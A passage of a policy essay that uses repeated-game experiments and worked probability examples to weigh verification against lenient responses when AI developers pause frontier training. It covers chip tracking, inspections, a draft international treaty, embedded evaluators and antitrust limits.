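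The errors may not be independent either. If South mistakes a data centre that serves users for one that trains models, it will probably make the same mistake next month. With the odds used earlier, a second bad signal that repeats the first observation leaves the chance of a breach at 50 percent instead of raising it to 90. This removes the main advantage of tit-for-two-tats. South would learn more from a different kind of evidence than from looking at the same building again.

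### Recovering from a breach

In the laboratory, the next round offers the same payoffs even after a defection. A short breach of a real pause may also leave later payoffs much the same, since a few weeks of extra training might give a developer a modest lead that others could close once they resumed. OpenAI's pause also shows that a company can stop after something has gone wrong.

But a developer that cheats keeps the trained model. If the model can speed up research, the developer's lead may grow even after training stops. Retaliation can't take this away, so the breach could be decisive in a way that no single move in the experiments was.

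How much this weakens the case for leniency depends on the size of the loss. In the Harvard game at b/c = 4, a player who mistakenly retaliates against a TFT partner loses about 21 points. Suppose a bad signal has a 50 percent chance of being correct, and a real breach has some chance of causing a permanent loss that immediate retaliation would prevent. If the loss is 48 points, the value of the whole relationship, overlooking the signal is better unless the chance that a breach causes the loss exceeds 89 percent. If the loss is ten times as large, that threshold falls to 9 percent.

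This calculation overstates the case for retaliation, since resuming training might not prevent the loss and would bring its own dangers. Still, even a modest risk of an irreversible loss would erase the small advantage that tit-for-two-tats had over TFT at Harvard. The much larger advantage of both strategies over grim might remain, because permanent retaliation cannot undo a decisive breach.

### Pausing by degrees

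In most of the experiments, a player either cooperated or defected, and knew which. A pause could be nearly as clear-cut if the rule were simple, such as a ban on training runs above a given amount of computing. But developers would want to keep serving users, and probably to continue safety research and small experiments. Under a speed limit like the one Amodei proposes, compliance would be a matter of degree.

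A company may not know whether it has itself complied with a pause. Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly approached its danger thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. If a pause depended on such a threshold, two honest companies could disagree about whether either had broken the pause. Contrite strategies would then fail, because they require players to recognise their own mistakes. The estimates of how many people use TF2T or grim with two strikes would also be a poor guide, since both rules assume that players agree on what counts as a defection.

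Being able to slow down by degrees also helps, because developers can answer a doubtful signal with a small response instead of either ignoring it or abandoning the pause. The generous partner in the Amsterdam coin game used small responses successfully.

### Several unequal players

The laboratory evidence on strategies comes from pairs of players with identical payoffs. The leading developers resemble these pairs in that they are few enough to watch one another individually. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

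But each of those countries has several developers, and Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need well-resourced ones in multiple countries. If five developers each face a 10 percent chance of a false alarm every month, at least one will be wrongly suspected in 41 percent of months, compared with 19 percent for two developers. If each has promised to pause only while everyone else does, any one of these alarms would give all five a reason to resume. The findings on how TFT and TF2T perform in pairs don't carry over to a group like this. The group experiments are closer, and in those, moderate punishment combined with noisy records failed to raise earnings.

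The developers also differ in how much they would lose by stopping and how easily others can watch them. Axios reports that US companies fear a slowdown would help China, where models that anyone can download are closing the gap. Downloadable models also let developers outside an agreement build on work they could not have done themselves. Overlooking a doubtful signal is riskier for a company just behind a rival than for one with a comfortable lead, so a single rule such as "forgive one in three" would suit few developers. In the experiments, individuals played for themselves, while a company's leaders answer to investors and governments. Reinders Folmer and colleagues found that noise did more harm when people represented a group, which suggests that companies may be quicker than students to read an ambiguous signal as a breach.

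## Better verification or more lenient responses to suspected breaches

A developer that can't tell whether its rivals have paused can look for better evidence or wait longer before acting on the evidence it has. Better evidence takes time to arrange, costs money and exposes secrets. Waiting does little harm while everyone is honest, but it gives a rival that cheats more time to train.

### Four rivals watched for a year

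In a hypothetical example, a developer watches four rivals that have all promised to pause training, and gets one signal about each every month for a year. The signal is bad 5 percent of the time if the rival is keeping its promise and 60 percent of the time if it is training. The errors are independent.

If the developer accuses a rival after a single bad signal, it will probably make a false accusation within the year. It receives 48 signals in that time, so if all four rivals are honest, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91 percent. When a rival does start training, the developer catches it in an average of 1/0.6 months, or about 1.7. If the developer waits for two bad signals in a row from the same rival, the chance of a false accusation falls to 10 percent, but catching a breach takes an average of (1 + 0.6)/0.6² months, or about 4.4.

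The table adds two variations. In one, a bad signal leads to an inspection in the same month, and the developer makes an accusation only if the inspectors also find a breach. The inspectors wrongly find a breach 5 percent of the time and miss a real one 10 percent of the time. In the other variation, the monthly signals are more accurate.

| Monthly signal | Developer accuses after | False accusation within a year | Average months to catch a breach | Breach still uncaught after three months |
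|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 60% detection | One bad signal | 91% | 1.7 | 6% |
| 5% false alarms, 60% detection | Two in a row | 10% | 4.4 | 50% |
| 5% false alarms, 60% detection | One, confirmed by inspection | 11% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1% false alarms, 90% detection | One bad signal | 38% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 1% false alarms, 90% detection | Two in a row | 0.4% | 2.3 | 11% |

Developers still need to be lenient when signals are better. Even with false alarms in only 1 percent of months, a developer that acts on every bad signal has more than one chance in three of wronging an honest rival. But better signals shorten the delay that leniency causes. Waiting for a second bad signal adds 2.8 months to the average breach with the poorer signals and only 1.2 months with the better ones.

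Inspection provides most of the benefit of waiting with much less delay. It also catches a rival that trains in alternate months, which the two-signal rule would mostly miss. But honest rivals would face a combined 2.4 unnecessary inspections a year.

### When a few months' lead is decisive

Suppose three months of secret training would give a rival an irreversible lead, but a response before then would prevent it. With the poorer signals, half of such breaches would succeed under the two-signal rule, compared with 6 percent under a rule of acting on the first signal.

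The better rule depends on how likely a breach is and how much worse it would be than a false accusation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of the rivals cheats this way during the year. With the poorer signals, acting at once lowers the chance of a decisive breach by about 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a false accusation by about 81, so it is worthwhile only if the breach would be at least 19 times as bad as the accusation. With the better signals, the breach would have to be at least 35 times as bad. A developer that thinks a breach would be about 25 times as bad should therefore act at once while its signals are poor and become more lenient once they improve.

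That figure depends largely on what the developer does after making an accusation. If it resumes training and the other companies follow, a false accusation ends the pause and may do nearly as much harm as a real breach. A false accusation does little harm if the developer only asks for an inspection, so it can ask for one at the first bad signal.

### What verification could consist of

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing an international AI agreement. It divides the work into preventing prohibited uses of known chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The next table shows which error each main method would reduce.

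| Method | Error it mainly reduces | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and chip tracking | Missed detection | Many chips are already in unknown places |
| Satellite and power evidence | Missed detection of undeclared sites | Shows that a site exists, but not what it is doing |
| Checks on computing workloads | Both, but especially false alarms | Needs access to the chips, and much of the technology is still experimental |
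| Inspectors | Both | Intrusive, labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Whistleblower channels | Missed detection | Depends on someone being willing to speak |

Chip tracking is feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. They think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

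Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable in satellite images. One automated system found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed the smaller ones. No one was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government or company hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

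Satellites can't tell training from serving users, but checks on the workload could. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that such checks might prove, for example that a group of chips is only serving users, or that a training run follows code the parties have agreed on. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats some of the declared computation to see whether the results match. The company sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's success. The startup Lucid Computing is testing such methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes.

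*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that the most thorough audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. In the ratings given by *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the more effective checks are also more invasive. It rates site visits as highly effective and invasive, and video inspections as moderately effective and somewhat less invasive. Checking a customer's stated use of its chips against its line of business isn't invasive, but its effectiveness is low. The paper also suggests using export controls, which already require some of these checks, as a trial for a broader AI agreement.

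None of these methods would reveal a small team working out how to train models with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes detecting such work through anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, financial intelligence and international search warrants. To prevent abuse, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent might have to approve each warrant.

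### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for combining these methods is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some existing models used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored data centres.

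They chose 16 partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. By the same estimate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, around the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need little more than a day. No monthly signal could reveal the training in time, so the treaty depends on chip tracking and whistleblowers to prevent such a site from existing.

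A looser ban would leave more time to respond. Two of the other proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The hidden site would need more than three years to reach that limit, and a site with 100,000 H100s would need about four months. Waiting 4.4 months to confirm a breach would therefore be safe with the hidden site but too slow for the larger one. These times will shrink if researchers keep finding more efficient methods, since the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about two thirds a year.

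Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Under their treaty, a country could request an inspection of a suspected site anywhere in the coalition, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

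The weak point of such inspections is that each one needs a consensus of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The other would still receive all the evidence the treaty's technical body collected, and a refusal would itself be evidence. But the inspection row in the earlier table assumes that inspectors always get in, which the draft treaty does not ensure for the two countries that matter most.

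### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspection has already begun on a smaller scale. In September 2026, Amodei called evaluators embedded in AI companies "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive access similar to what employees have. METR has six people there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

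Embedded evaluators could reduce missed detections because they see work in progress. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss a secret training run, since the company would never submit the resulting model for testing.

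Anthropic uses evaluators partly because some of what they need to see, such as details of its computing and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish. It shows them this information, and they publish their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the arrangement. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

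In a pause, those other developers are the companies that need convincing, and they would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence. That may be less of a problem for a pause than for a risk assessment, because a finding that no training run above an agreed size is under way reveals almost nothing. In this approach, which Amodo calls structured transparency, the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders may check and keep everything else secret.

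OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither team's assignment includes checking whether OpenAI has stopped training anything.

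Altman promised outside researchers access like employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The risk of losing access matters less for a pause than for safety in general, because rivals would notice if Anthropic expelled its evaluators during a pause and could treat the expulsion as a very bad signal. The small staff is a more serious limit, because six people can't watch every cluster that a large developer uses.

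Six more companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. No Chinese developer is among the six.

### Asking before retaliating

While the evidence remains imperfect, a developer can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose each rival in the invented example has a 10 percent chance of being in breach. With the poorer signals, one bad signal raises that chance to 57 percent, which is a good reason to ask questions but a weak one for resuming training. A second bad signal in a row raises it to 94 percent if the breach is continuing. With the better signals, a single bad one raises it to 91 percent.

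The treaty follows roughly this order. A country with a concern notifies the suspected country, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the council can arrange an inspection. After finding a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres are a last resort, though countries may skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

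Allowing a suspect five days to explain also gives a cheat five more days to train and perhaps hide the evidence. This delay is small compared with the 1.7 months that the developer in the example needs to get its first bad signal. It would matter most near the end of a decisive training run.

Most excuses in the Nottingham experiment were false, so a company should support its explanation with evidence others can check, such as records of what its chips were doing or a site visit. Offering this evidence would be a modest burden for an honest company but would risk exposing one that is hiding a training run.

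The early steps should also do as little harm as possible. Small penalties based on poor evidence did more harm than good in the Bonn experiment, and answering each bad signal with a short training run could do the same. Questions and inspections avoid this problem because they improve the evidence and leave the pause in place.

### Turning private suspicions into shared evidence

Rivals could also improve their evidence by pooling it. Suppose four developers each have their own signal about a fifth, with the poorer error rates, and a joint body makes an accusation only if at least two of the four signals are bad in the same month. The chance of a false alarm falls from 5 percent to 1.4 percent, and the chance of detecting a breach rises from 60 to 82 percent. Pooling therefore achieves most of the improvement that the better signals in the table would bring, without new technology, but this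 depends on the four developers having separate sources.

A shared finding also turns private signals into a public one, so the accused company knows what the charge is and can answer it.

The idea of a joint body for AI companies goes back at least to 2023, when *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed one. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and on similar models, and so would the other developers. They would resume only after someone had studied the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between the developers, a single auditor that all of them hire, and a legal requirement. They thought the single auditor was close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, but expected developers to be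 wary of giving it so much power.

METR has since done something similar on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and one for the public. The exercise showed that four rivals will give the same outsider information that they won't give one another, but it assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies and did not test whether METR could verify a pause.

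Governments may find pooling information harder than companies do, because an intelligence agency that reports a hidden data centre may reveal how it found out. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose would protect such sources, but countries would be free to decide what to share.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law could prevent companies from making such an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, usually regardless of their reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way. Even if the court considered the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

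Verification, duties to notify and penalties for cheating make a pause more reliable, but they also increase the legal risk because they help to prove that the companies have an agreement. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but each has little assurance that the others will pause too. Felstead considers a mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, because each company signs a contract only with the auditor. This arrangement is still risky, since one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

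New guidance from the competition authorities would help. A law requiring companies to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use one to hide ordinary collusion.

### What should come first

Scher and colleagues, Amodo and others would verify first because distrustful rivals will not rely on one another's promises. Anthropic's offer to pause also depends on verification. The drawback is that better verification takes time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that can report securely on their own use, although inspectors could do much of the work in the meantime. During those years the number of chips would grow and the computing needed for a dangerous model would probably fall, so inspectors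 would have more to find.

The alternative is to begin with lenient norms and improve verification over time. This is legally easier and suits rivals who mostly want the pause to succeed, but it is dangerous if even one rival wants to exploit the leniency. With the poorer signals in the example, a lenient developer would miss half of all breaches lasting three months.

Starting with short pauses limits that danger. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Over a three-month pause, the two-signal rule would have only a 2 percent chance of producing a false accusation against any of the four rivals. A company that cheated could gain at most three months, and the companies would learn how often their signals are wrong. But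 if a three-month lead could be decisive, even a short pause needs inspectors from the start. Scher and colleagues also suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

Better evidence and more patience help little if nobody can respond effectively to a proven breach. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but don't settle what the response should be. Companies can threaten to resume training, but that punishes everyone and may come too late to matter. Governments can order a company to stop. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address Gyges's complaint that a company can dismiss its own inspectors. None of the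 three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Such laws face opposition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The laws would also bind only companies under American jurisdiction, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

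Harsher responses also require stronger evidence. With the poorer signals, the two-signal rule still produces a false accusation in about one year out of ten. That rate would be tolerable if an accusation led to an inspection, far too high if it led to sanctions, and completely unacceptable if it led to an attack on a data centre.
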